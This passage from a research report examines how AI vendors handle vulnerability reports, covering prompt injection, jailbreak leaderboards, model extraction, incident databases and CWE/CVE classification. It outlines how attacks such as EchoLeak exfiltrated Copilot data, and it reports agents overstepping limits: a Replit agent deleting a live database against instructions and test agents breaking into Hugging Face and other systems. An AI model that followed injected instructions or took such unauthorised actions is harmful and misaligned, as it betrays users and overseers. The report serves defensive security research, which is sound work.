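where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k suppliers from n. If Microsoft had also released its fix, the corresponding chance would be about 35%. The comparison gives some reason to suspect that AI flaws get slower treatment, but the detailed accounts of how reports stalled are more useful than the totals.

### Six reports to AI companies

The cases below are more recent than Trojan Source, and all of them concern language models.

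| Flaw and recipient | Reported | Response | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection in GPT-3, to OpenAI | 3 May 2022 | Receipt confirmed within 30 minutes; flaw still present months later | 22 September 2022 |
| Extraction of ChatGPT's training data, to OpenAI | 30 August 2023 | Researchers allowed 90 days for a fix | November 2023 |
| Theft of part of a model, to OpenAI, Google and others | Before March 2024 | OpenAI and Google changed their products before publication | March 2024 |
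| Links that submit an attacker's instructions to ChatGPT, to OpenAI | 15 April 2025 | OpenAI changed the product | After the change |
| Universal jailbreak, to xAI | October 2025 | Automated reply only | August 2026, without the method |
| Exposure of other people's data in ChatGPT, to OpenAI | By July 2026 | Report reopened, rated top priority, paid $2,000 and marked as fixed | 2026 |

In *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022), the AI security company Preamble published its first email to OpenAI about what people now call prompt injection. It sent more examples the next day. *Responsible Disclosure of AI Vulnerabilities* (2025), another Preamble post, explains that the flaw had no quick fix and was still present when other researchers found it and their discovery went viral on Twitter. Preamble's report therefore stayed private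 for 142 days, until the flaw was already in the news.

It would be unfair to call this simple neglect. David C of the NCSC still thought in 2025 that developers might never eliminate prompt injection. Preamble itself writes in *5 Years of Defending AI and the Vulnerability Class* that the flaw wasn't a critical threat to customers in 2022, when language models were much more limited and isolated. Preamble has a commercial interest in having found the flaw first, though the published emails support its dates.

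xAI's failure to reply to Barton-Cooper's report is harder to excuse. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that the report included screenshots of several dangerous answers, including redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. A company could at least reply to such a report, even if it reasonably disputes the severity or takes months to fix the flaw.

Companies outside AI also leave reports unanswered. *The Tragedy of Convenience* describes an effort to report leaks of user data to ordinary online services, in which 132 domains never responded and the researchers couldn't reach another 27. One provider said it had mistaken the real report for a scam because it received so many fake bug reports.

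Vendors responded much better to *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024). The researchers recovered one layer of two older OpenAI models for under $20 and estimated that recovering the same layer of GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost under $2,000. OpenAI approved the tests in advance, confirmed the results and asked the researchers to withhold one number about its newer models. OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to make the attack harder, and the researchers published only after those changes were in place.

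Few outsiders could expect so much cooperation. Nine of the paper's 14 authors worked at Google DeepMind and one at OpenAI, the two companies that made changes. The vendors also had an interest in protecting their own models, and the fix involved changing interface settings rather than the model.

Some of the same people had reported a few months earlier that ChatGPT's training data could be extracted. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) recovered more than ten thousand passages of training text for about $200. They found the flaw on 11 July, reported it 50 days later and waited another 90 days before publishing. In early August, before the report, other people independently noticed ChatGPT's odd behaviour, and at least one posted about it publicly without realising that the text came from the training data. An embargo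 can't protect users for long when others are already discussing the flaw. By November, Nasr and colleagues believed it was safe to publish, but their belief is weaker evidence of a fix than the changes OpenAI and Google made in 2024.

The other two cases are smaller and more routine. *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface*, an advisory from the security company Tenable, describes a link that could make ChatGPT act on an attacker's instructions as soon as the page opened. OpenAI responded by adding protection against automatic submission and changing how ChatGPT handles web addresses. The case contrasts with Preamble's because OpenAI could close one of the ways hostile text reached the model, even though it couldn't stop the model from following such text in general.

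Uzonyi (2026), in *URGENT*, reports that ChatGPT showed him other people's personal and health data. He says that triage of his report initially failed, but that OpenAI's programme later reopened it and paid him. When a chatbot prints what looks like a stranger's medical record, triage staff can't tell from a screenshot whether the chatbot leaked it or invented it. Uzonyi calls this the "hallucination–breach ambiguity problem". The company can check its own records to find out, but only if triage staff take the report seriously.

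In these cases, a quick reply did not reliably lead to a quick fix. OpenAI confirmed Preamble's report within half an hour but couldn't fix the flaw for months, and the bounty platforms that received the Trojan Source reports replied within hours but rejected many of them. The type of repair seems to have mattered more. The clearest fixes changed the software around a model, such as an interface setting or the handling of a link. The flaw that went unfixed the longest came from how the model itself treats text. Six cases are too few to establish a rule, but this pattern fits the technical arguments about why AI flaws are hard to patch.

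### Did the reports cause the fixes?

A company that fixes a flaw after receiving a report might have fixed it anyway, so it is easy to give reports too much credit. *Exposure and remediation in the French maritime sector* (2026), a study from outside AI, assessed 129 organisations externally and found 475 security problems. In March 2026, the researchers sent individual reports covering 40 of the organisations. Eight months later, about half of the serious problems were gone, and the rate was the same whether or not an organisation had received a report.

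A trade newspaper had published a summary of the study in April, which may have prompted some of the organisations without a report to act. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat every later improvement as a response to the researcher who reported the flaw. For example, Boucher inferred Google Translate's partial fix from how the system behaved, and Google might have made the same improvement in a routine update. The report on stealing part of a model is much more likely to have prompted the changes that followed, because the researchers discussed the attack with OpenAI, and both companies adopted protections like those the paper suggested.

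### Old attacks on new models

Testing published attacks on later models can also show what vendors did, without relying on researchers' accounts of their own reports. The largest recent test is in *AI Security Leaderboard* by Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), who work with FAR.AI, the non-profit that Gleave leads. They collected 67 jailbreak building blocks, mostly from papers, code repositories and online forums, and combined them into complete attacks.

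The team adapted most of the published methods because it expected vendors to have blocked the exact prompts that were widely circulated. The test therefore measures whether vendors have protected their models against a general method, which is harder than blocking one prompt.

In the week of 13 July 2026, the team tried 1,000 random combinations and 500 chosen by experts on four leading models. The harmful requests covered chemical weapons, biological weapons, explosive weapons, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on more than 75% of requests in at least one of these five areas.

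| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert-chosen combinations | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

Each percentage is the share of combinations that passed the 75% mark, not the chance that a single attempt will succeed. A model that complied with 70% of requests would score zero.

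Newer versions weren't always safer. The experts found ten universal jailbreaks for biological weapons in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 did about as badly or worse in the other four areas. One of those areas was chemical weapons, the subject of some of the answers Barton-Cooper had sent to xAI nine months earlier. Nobody has shown that his jailbreak still works, but xAI had evidently not solved the wider problem.

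The two models that resisted come from OpenAI and Anthropic, which pay for universal jailbreaks, while the two that failed come from Google and SpaceXAI, which exclude jailbreaks from their bounties. This pattern does not establish that the bounties work. If any two of the four models were equally likely to resist, there would be a one in six chance that they were the two whose developers pay. A company that spends heavily on safeguards is also more likely to pay people to test them, so the bounties may result from that effort rather than cause it.

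Many jailbreaks could also exist despite a score of zero. When 1,000 randomly chosen combinations all fail, the share that work is probably below 0.3%, but the team counted more than 100 million possible combinations. If only 0.01% of them worked, there would still be more than 10,000 universal jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention that someone found a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

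Smaller tests also suggest that well-known methods keep working in some form. Owiredu-Ashley found that familiar disguises for harmful requests still worked, although with only 15 conversations the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 52%. Zhang and colleagues found that a decade-old image method still worked on xAI's image editor. A vendor may well have read about a method and blocked the best-known examples without stopping the method.

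Attack reports can still help defenders after a vendor has dealt with them. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) used 28 jailbreaks to study what models can do once someone bypasses their safeguards. Most came from experienced testers, including some who had submitted them to Anthropic's bounty, and the rest came from academic papers. Outsiders who see only whether a company paid for a report miss this kind of use.

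### Published defences

Researchers publish defences as well as attacks, and companies have adopted some of them quickly. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces before Carlini and colleagues' paper appeared, and the makers of several code editors and hosting sites had protections against Trojan Source ready on publication day. These defences required only easy changes to ordinary software. The interface changes still inconvenienced some developers, who had used the affected settings to steer a model's output. Other defences that Carlini and colleagues considered would have made the output less accurate or required the vendor to track users' queries.

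The protection was also incomplete. Carlini and colleagues estimated that banning the combined use of two interface features would make their attack ten times as expensive, but it would not stop the attack. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, they estimated that the price might rise from $2,000 to $20,000, which a rival company could easily afford. This weakness matters less because they saw no immediate practical use for the stolen layer.

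Defences inside the model seem to take longer. In 2022, Preamble proposed marking which text a model should trust, so that it wouldn't obey instructions hidden in a user's data. In 2026, Timm and colleagues were still advising developers to strengthen the "instruction hierarchy", which ranks instructions by their source for much the same purpose.

Timm and colleagues also recommend checking a model's inputs, reasoning and outputs with separate filters. They write that several leading developers already use publicly described defences of this sort in their products. One example is Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which the company invites researchers to bypass in its biology bounty. No one seems to have measured how long such defences usually take to get from paper to product, so it is hard to say whether companies are slow to adopt them.

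Companies have good reason to be careful. In 2020, for example, Tramèr and colleagues broke 13 defences. Researchers already knew that a fair test needs an adaptive attack, one designed for the particular defence. The share of defence papers with such tests had risen from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Yet most of the 13 defences fell to attacks simpler than the ones their inventors had tried, and most left the model no better protected than it would have been without them.

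Some defences did harm. Their inventors had combined them with adversarial training (training a model on examples of attacks), and many of the combinations were less robust than adversarial training alone. A company that rushed to adopt one of these would have spent money and made its product less secure.

These results may slightly overstate how weak the defences are. The researchers assumed an attacker who knew everything about the model, whereas someone attacking a commercial service usually sees only its answers. They also chose the 13 defences to illustrate different ideas rather than at random. But *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that stronger adaptive attacks also get past defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, so the problem isn't confined to older image classifiers.

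The same caution applies to the good results for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The FAR.AI team left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses, which are closer to the kind that defeated the 13 defences. Its test shows that some developers have dealt with common, fixed attacks, but a determined attacker would also try adaptive ones.

Vendors can therefore reasonably be slow to adopt a defence that only its inventors have tested. Delay is harder to justify for filters that competitors already run, since these are available and seem to stop at least the cheap attacks. A filter that raises the cost of a jailbreak well above $58 is worth having even if it can be broken. The failure of experimental defences in 2020 isn't a strong reason for Google and SpaceXAI to lack their competitors' protections, though they may have other reasons, such as a worry about blocking legitimate questions.

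### Which cases become public

Security papers usually describe a flaw in detail but say little about how the vendor handled it, as the Cambridge team complained in Light Blue Touchpaper's *Talking Trojan* (2022). For example, *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) was sent before publication to organisations that make popular chatbots. Its ethics statement says this gave them time to consider safeguards, but not whether any did.

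People are more likely to write about a report when the company ignored it or the attack was famous. If a company fixes a minor flaw within days and pays the researcher $500, there is little to publish. Including such cases would make vendors look better. But researchers who get no answer may also give up without telling anyone, and including those cases would make vendors look worse, so it isn't clear whether the published cases make vendors look better or worse than they are. Non-disclosure agreements hide both successes and failures in the biology bounties at OpenAI and Anthropic.

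The public cases also come from a narrow group of companies. OpenAI received five of the six reports in the table above, and none went to the smaller vendors that make up most of Piao and colleagues' sample. Several of the people who reported flaws were also unusual because they worked for Google DeepMind or for companies that sell security services. The Cambridge team asked other researchers to publish how their own disclosures went, including the uneventful ones. That would help, but only the vendors know how many reports they received and how long each flaw took to fix.

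## Whether research and policies address the failures that occur in use

Researchers and vendors could agree on which flaws matter and both be wrong about which ones harm people. To test whether their priorities match reported harms, Piao and colleagues compared the flaws named in vendors' policies with security papers and with the AI Incident Database, which relies heavily on news reports. They concluded that papers and policies focus on technical attacks, while most public incidents involve problems with content, such as toxic or false answers. Their figures support this conclusion better for papers than for policies.

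### Incidents, papers and policies

The database held 1,130 incidents up to December 2024, and the researchers linked about 320 of them to 47 vendors in their sample. They sorted these incidents with a risk taxonomy from MIT. Discrimination and toxicity made up 26%, failures and limitations of AI systems 25%, misinformation 15% and breaches of privacy 11%. The first and third groups add up to 41%, which is a lot but not "most". (The paper also gives 47% for toxic content and false information, which doesn't fit unless some incidents have more than one label.)

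The team screened 359 papers from four leading security conferences between 2020 and 2024 and kept 260, dropping those on subjects such as usability and using AI to detect attacks. Adversarial examples, data poisoning and model extraction accounted for over half of the papers.

The table compares the three sources, using the study's own counts of the flaws that policies name.

| Subject | Papers | Flaws named in policies | Flaws accepted in policies | Incidents |
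|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial examples, poisoning and model extraction | Over 50% | 16% | 20% | Under 10%, not counting poisoning |
| Harmful, false or prohibited output | At most about 11% | 24% | 16% | 41% |

(The 11% is what remains after two groups of papers. Adversarial attacks and instruction tuning make up at least 64%, and model extraction and inversion another 25%.)

Policies resemble the incidents more than the papers in their treatment of the three classic attacks. Their treatment of harmful output falls between the two, closer to the papers. Policies differ from the papers mainly because they give so much space to ordinary security outcomes, such as one customer seeing another's data.

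Piao and colleagues also contrast the 41% of incidents that involve content with the 5% of vendors that accept reports about it. The comparison makes the mismatch look worse than it is, because one figure is a share of incidents and the other is a share of vendors. Few vendors accept any AI flaw by name, and as many accept reports of harmful output as accept reports of prompt injection. The difference is that three times as many vendors refuse reports of harmful output.

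### What the incident database misses

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*, a 2026 paper, lists six steps before an incident appears in a public database. Someone must detect the harm, recognise AI as the cause, record it and report it, and the database's operators must then pick up the report and judge it to be in scope. Dramatic harm to an English-speaking consumer who complains loudly is likely to pass all six, but a company that discovers that its model has been stolen may not tell anyone.

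These biases multiply. If a toxic answer is twice as likely as a quiet breach to pass each of three stages, it is eight times as likely to enter the database.

The study's figures suggest that attacks on AI systems probably made up between 4% and 10% of the recorded incidents, against 41% for content. If content incidents were about four to ten times as likely to be recorded as attacks, the two would actually be equally common. Nobody knows the true ratio, but one in that range is plausible.

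The bias may also be changing. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI agents, argues that public interest in AI increases the number of reported incidents, while familiarity makes each one less newsworthy. It suggests that under-reporting is the much larger effect. Companies' own records would help, and *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that the EU AI Act requires some developers to report serious incidents. But those reports go to authorities, so outsiders may never see them.

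Disclosure policies would be hard to judge even from a complete database of incidents. Their purpose is to get flaws fixed before anyone exploits them, so a policy that worked perfectly for model extraction would leave no model extraction incidents to count. A count could be low because the attack is unimportant, because victims don't report it or because the defences work.

The sample of papers also leaves out much of the work on bias and harm. Of the three examples Piao and colleagues cite, two appeared at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability, and one at CHI, a conference on how people use computers. The comparison therefore shows what security researchers study, but does not show that academics neglect the harms in the database.

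### Whether offensive content belongs in a disclosure policy

Piao and colleagues compare language models to spell-checkers. Nobody expects the maker of a spell-checker to stop it from correcting the spelling in abusive letters. The analogy is imperfect because a spell-checker doesn't write the letter, but Piao and colleagues are probably right not to insist that vendors treat offensive content as a security flaw.

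A bug bounty works best when one person can demonstrate one fault. If a chatbot gave slightly worse career advice to women, for example, a single conversation would prove very little, and the company could find the pattern much more easily in its own usage data. Piao and colleagues therefore recommend that vendors set up separate channels for safety reports, monitor how people use the product, and share data so that outside researchers can study the harm.

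On this view, the 5% figure matters less than whether vendors have another way to learn about these problems. OpenAI accounts for 26% of the company mentions in misinformation incidents, but it puts misinformation "strictly out of scope" of its bounty. That exclusion is hard to defend unless another team tracks the problem.

### Agents in 2025 and 2026

The Edinburgh incident data stop just before AI agents came into wide use. No one seems to have sorted later incidents in the same way, so it is unclear whether content still accounts for the largest share. The best newer evidence covers only agents. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collects 487 public records of agent failures, attacks and demonstrations from 2022 to early September 2026. It separates cases that harmed a real person or organisation from cases in which a researcher only showed that harm was possible.

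Two cases from mid-2025 illustrate the difference. In July, a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database after being told repeatedly not to change anything. In June, researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data without the user clicking on it, but nobody documented harm to a customer.

The last two columns of the table cover only generative AI systems that took an action themselves. They leave out systems such as robots and vehicles.

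| How the event came to light | All records | With real harm | Generative agents that acted | With real harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempt in the wild | 110 | 92 | 56 | 44 |
| Failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 | 38 | 34 |
| Flaw disclosed by a researcher or vendor | 199 | 2 | 164 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 | 78 | 1 |
| Total | 487 | 184 | 336 | 81 |

Of the 81 harmful cases involving generative agents, 34 (42%) had no attacker. Little security research addresses such cases. For example, Kumar and colleagues examined InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 tests for agents, and found that every test involves an attacker's hidden instruction, so an agent could pass all of them and still delete a database on its own.

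Disclosure policies also overlook some failures that occur in use. OpenAI's rule on hijacked agents, for instance, applies only when an attacker's text is involved, and a customer who loses a database without an attack would probably contact technical support instead of a security team.

The table also shows that 242 of the 336 records (72%) are disclosures or demonstrations, and that only three of these involved real harm. Researchers are supposed to find flaws before attackers do, so this does not mean they are studying imaginary problems. The proportions depend heavily on who publishes. One independent research site supplied 75 of the 336 records, none of which involved real harm.

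Kumar and colleagues warn against treating their figures as failure rates or trends, and disclose that their employer sells security products for agents. The registry also excludes deepfakes, audits of biased output and most text-only jailbreaks, so it can't show whether those problems have become more or less common.

In 2026, some agents attacked unrelated organisations. OpenAI's August technical report describes how its agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI worked out that its agents were probably responsible. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026) cites reports of other incidents during testing at Anthropic and Meta, and *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) cites an NBC News report that a Google model gained unauthorised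 access to three systems.

Neither the papers nor the policies cover these incidents well. Most security papers assume a human attacker and an AI victim, but in these incidents the AI attacked, and no outsider had told it to. Disclosure policies are written for researchers who have found a flaw in a product, but Hugging Face was a victim that didn't at first know whose product had attacked it.

### Whether real attackers use academic methods

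Even where an attacker is involved, he may not behave like the ones in academic papers. Many papers on adversarial examples rely on gradients, which measure how a model's error changes when each part of the input changes slightly. A standard attack moves every part of the input a small step in the most damaging direction:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x))

Here x is the original input, ε is the size of the step, L is the model's error and ∇L(x) is the gradient. The attacker needs the model's internal details to calculate the gradient exactly, though a similar model may work as a substitute.

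In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) looked for such attacks in the AI Incident Database and found none. They then obtained data from a security company's phishing detector, which in July 2022 could not confidently classify about 9,000 web pages. The vast majority of these pages were unlike anything in its training data. In a small sample of the rest, the phishers had used simple tricks that were decades old.

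This evidence is useful because it comes from a working product, but the sample includes only pages that the detector classified with low confidence. A very successful attack could have made the detector classify a page as safe with high confidence, which would have kept that page out of the 9,000.

The second case helps explain why attackers might not bother with gradients. Facebook's spam detector has four layers, and the first ones block crude mass attacks, including attempts to learn about the system by querying it repeatedly. Few messages reach the layer where deep learning matters most. Facebook also delays its response, so a spammer may not find out what triggered it.

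The third case concerns how researchers measure an attacker's effort. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector, the winning team used 320 queries but was the last to submit. The third-place team used 608 queries and submitted first. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing. A criminal might well prefer the faster method, yet academics usually measure effort in queries. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences from 2019 to 2021 and found that three gave a cost in money and none counted people's time.

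The paper is more cautious than its title and says that real attackers may compute gradients after all, "but we cannot prove it (yet)". *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on detecting network intrusions, still cites it for the lack of evidence that attackers do so. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) adds that academics staged some well-known "real-world" attacks with no malicious purpose.

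Gradient research may be useful even if criminals never use gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that an attacker could make random changes to a file and keep the ones that work best. This is slower than a gradient attack but exploits the same weakness. A defender can therefore use a gradient attack to find out quickly how weak the model is, though it is a poor guide to what an attacker will do.

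### What practitioners say

The older studies describe companies unprepared for attacks on their models. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) reported interviews with 28 organisations, most of which lacked the tools to protect their systems, detect attacks or respond to them. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 139 practitioners and found that those who already knew about machine-learning security saw the threats differently. Apruzzese and colleagues quote "Why do so?" as a typical answer from practitioners asked whether they secured their models.

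The most detailed study, *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024), surveyed 271 practitioners between April and July 2023 to find out whether the conditions that academic attacks need exist in practice. It covered six kinds of attack, including poisoning, adversarial examples and model extraction, and found that all six were possible on at least some of the practitioners' systems.

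Papers often assumed that attackers had more access than practitioners gave them. Of 16 papers on poisoning, 13 assumed that attackers could alter between 10% and 30% of the training data. Fewer than 11% of practitioners took that share of their data from public sources, where a stranger might tamper with it. Only 4% gave outsiders access to both the model and its inputs, which the strongest attacks with adversarial examples require. About 35% gave outsiders enough access for the weaker version, in which attackers can only send inputs.

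The survey also asked how many queries an outsider could make.

| Queries allowed | Practitioners | Model extraction papers needing this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 5 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 9 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 16 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 10 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | |
| No answer | 19.1% | |

Grosse and colleagues conclude that most papers study numbers of queries that are rare in practice. This conclusion is a little harsh, because a system with no limit is open to every attack in the table. The 2016 attack that used 1,150 queries to copy a decision tree would have been possible on up to 24% of the systems.

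Newer evidence is thin. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) reports that professionals with a security background worry more about attacks on models than those with a machine-learning background. But the study surveyed only 12 people, some recruited at a 2023 conference, and ran six statistical tests. Neither security result (p = 0.017 and p = 0.035) falls below the threshold of about 0.008 that the usual correction for six tests requires.

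These studies suggest that companies had some good reasons to ignore the research. Until about 2023, much of it concerned attackers with more access, patience and mathematical skill than the ones companies encountered. But the organisations interviewed in 2020 lacked the tools to detect attacks, so the fact that they noticed none is weak evidence that none took place.

The excuse is much weaker for language models, because an attacker who hides an instruction in a CV needs no gradients, no copy of the model and very few queries. The six attacks in the 2023 survey included neither prompt injection nor jailbreaks, and the researchers excluded people who worked only with tools such as ChatGPT. No one seems to have published a survey of similar size since. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) describes interviews with security staff about language models. The interviewers presented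 five specific risks, partly because the staff might not have thought of them.

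## Shared names and severity scales for AI flaws

When a company receives a flaw report, the category it chooses can determine which team handles the report, how severe the flaw looks and whether the flaw appears in later statistics. If no category fits, staff may reject the report or file it as something else. In 2025, for example, Microsoft fixed a prompt injection flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot but filed it under a general category for injection. A count of prompt injection flaws by category will therefore miss one of the best-known cases.

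### The main lists

| List | Maintainer | What it covers | AI coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE | MITRE, a US non-profit, with funding from the US cybersecurity agency CISA | Individual vulnerabilities in particular products | AI flaws get ordinary entries |
| CWE | MITRE | Types of weakness that lead to vulnerabilities | First AI entry in March 2018; a separate AI view since April 2026 |
| OWASP Top 10 for language-model applications | The OWASP Foundation, a non-profit | The ten leading risks for products built on language models | First list in 2023, revised for 2025 |
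| ATLAS | MITRE | Techniques for attacking AI systems | AI only; available by August 2023 |
| AI 100-2 | NIST, the US standards agency | Attacks on machine learning and ways to limit them | AI only; available in some form by August 2023, current edition 2025 |
| AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) | The AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, a non-profit | Reports of single failures, and failures that recur | AI only |

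ATLAS, CWE and CVE cover different things. Suppose a guest hides instructions in a message to a hotel's booking assistant, and the assistant reveals another guest's address. Hiding the instructions is a technique, which belongs in ATLAS. The assistant's inability to tell instructions from data is a weakness, which belongs in CWE. The flaw in this particular assistant could get its own CVE entry.

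CVE is by far the largest, with 327,000 entries by April 2026 and 502 organisations able to issue its numbers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). Lindsey Cerkovnik of CISA said that AI companies should be better represented in the programme. She seems to have been thinking mainly of bugs that AI models find in other people's software, so her remarks don't suggest that CVE will soon include more flaws in the models themselves.

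CWE has few entries specific to AI. MITRE's new AI view, *CWE-1448*, contains 17 of the list's 944 weaknesses, and 13 of those are ordinary software weaknesses that often occur in AI products. The four specific to AI are adversarial examples, prompt injection, failure to check a generative model's output, and badly chosen model settings. Model extraction and data poisoning have no AI-specific entry. MITRE explains that AI attacks are still hard to separate from the weaknesses behind them. Data poisoning, for instance, is clearly an attack, but it is less clear what the developer did wrong by training on public data.

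AVID accepts jailbreaks most readily. Of the first 124 reports in AVID's *Database* for 2026, 58 are copies of CVE entries and nearly all the rest are jailbreaks, most of them tested on several companies' models. But AVID relies on a "working definition" of an AI vulnerability. Its current release contains only reports of single failures, with no new entries for recurring ones.

### From first paper to first entry

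| Attack | Starting point | First CWE entry | First OWASP entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial examples | Szegedy and colleagues, December 2013 | March 2018 (4 years 3 months) | No separate entry |
| Model extraction | Tramèr and colleagues, 2016 | None by April 2026 (over 9 years) | 2023, as model theft (7 years) |
| Prompt injection | Greshake and colleagues, February 2023 | November 2024 (21 months) | By October 2023 (8 months or less) |

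Each delay starts from the paper usually cited for that attack, though earlier starting points are possible. Starting from Preamble's private report to OpenAI in May 2022 would make both delays for prompt injection nine months longer.

CVE has no comparable delay because it lists individual flaws instead of types of attack.

Most of the 21 months passed before MITRE received the prompt injection entry. According to the history in MITRE's *CWE-1427*, Max Rattray of the security company Praetorian submitted it in June 2024, and MITRE published it five months later. CWE depends partly on outsiders to propose entries, and academics get little credit for doing so.

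CWE has been even slower than disclosure policies to include model extraction. It still had no entry for the attack in 2026.

### One flaw under several names

EchoLeak is the Copilot flaw that Microsoft filed as general injection. Researchers at the security company Aim Labs found it, and Ravia (2025) describes how it worked in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*. An attacker sent an employee an email with instructions written as if for a human reader, which got them past Microsoft's filter for prompt injections. When the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents and followed the instructions. It put confidential information into an image's web address, and the employee's browser sent the information out when trying to load the image.

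Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft finished fixing it in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025). Microsoft published the CVE entry on 11 June and told the researchers that the flaw had affected no customers.

| Scheme | EchoLeak's category | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| CVE | CVE-2025-32711, "information disclosure" | Microsoft's entry |
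| CWE | CWE-74, injection | Microsoft's entry |
| OWASP | LLM01, prompt injection; partly LLM02 and LLM04 | The discoverers' report |
| ATLAS | Prompt injection | Closest match |
| NIST AI 100-2 | Indirect prompt injection | Closest match |
| AVID | A report of a single failure | AVID's definitions |
| Microsoft's AI severity table | Prompt injection, critical | The table's criteria |

The schemes all classify the flaw as an attacker getting instructions into a place meant for data, but they differ in how specific they are. Microsoft chose a broader category than CWE's prompt injection category, which was nearly seven months old when Microsoft published the entry. In August 2025, INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, listed the flaw under CWE-77, command injection. The copy of Microsoft's entry at GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, now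 lists CWE-74, which is broader still. Microsoft probably changed the category at some point, though INCIBE may have chosen its own.

Microsoft's choice is defensible. In its notes on the prompt injection category, MITRE warns that a different category may be needed when the instructions come from a third party, as they did in EchoLeak, or when the problem is a jailbreak. But MITRE also includes chatbot jailbreaks in *CWE-1039*, its category for adversarial examples, and there it treats "jailbreak" as another name for prompt injection. Someone could read both entries and still not know how to classify a jailbreak.

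Other companies do use the prompt injection category, CWE-1427. GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* pages include a flaw that Amazon filed under it in August 2026 and one from GitLab in October. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) covers another Copilot flaw, from June 2026, which the company filed as ordinary command injection. Entries under CWE-1427 may therefore increase because more companies have adopted the category, even if prompt injection has not become more common.

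### Why a jailbreak fits CVE badly

A CVE entry normally tells customers which versions of a product are affected and which update fixes them. Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, so the entry for EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, has a dash where the version number should be. Customers had nothing to install, and Microsoft published the entry only for transparency, as heise online's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows risk of AI agents* explains.

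Tools built around CVE can oddly handle flaws that a vendor has already fixed on its own servers. Security teams use an automated estimate called EPSS to judge how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. Microsoft removed the EchoLeak flaw from its servers, so nobody can exploit it there. In November 2026, about 18 months after the fix, GCVE still showed an EPSS estimate of 7% for EchoLeak, higher than for 94% of other vulnerabilities.

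EchoLeak shows that a flaw in a hosted AI product can get a CVE entry. Jailbreaks are harder to list. When one works on several companies' models, it is unclear whose vulnerability it is and how many vulnerabilities to count. AVID has separate reports for jailbreaks disguised as a screenplay, a fashion design and a haiku, which could be separate flaws or one flaw that testers reached in different ways. A developer that blocks one prompt also can't honestly mark the entry as fixed if a reworded version still works.

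Above all, a jailbreak may have none of the effects that traditional vulnerability scoring looks for, such as leaked data or altered files.

### What the standard score measures

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates flaws from 0 to 10. In version 3.1, which both Microsoft and the US National Vulnerability Database used for EchoLeak, the basic calculation is

impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)]

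exploitability = 8.22 × V × K × P × U

score = impact + exploitability, rounded up to one decimal place, with a maximum of 10

C, I and A stand for the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability, and each is 0, 0.22 or 0.56. V stands for how the attacker reaches the product, K for how complex the attack is, P for what access it requires and U for whether a user has to do something. The score is zero if the impact is zero.

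The US database scored EchoLeak as a serious loss of confidentiality only. That gives an impact of 3.6 and an exploitability of 3.9, for a score of 7.5, or "high". Microsoft scored it 9.3, or "critical", because it judged that the attack could also alter some data and that the damage spread beyond the vulnerable component, which changes the formula slightly. Both scores are reasonable, and the difference between them has little to do with AI.

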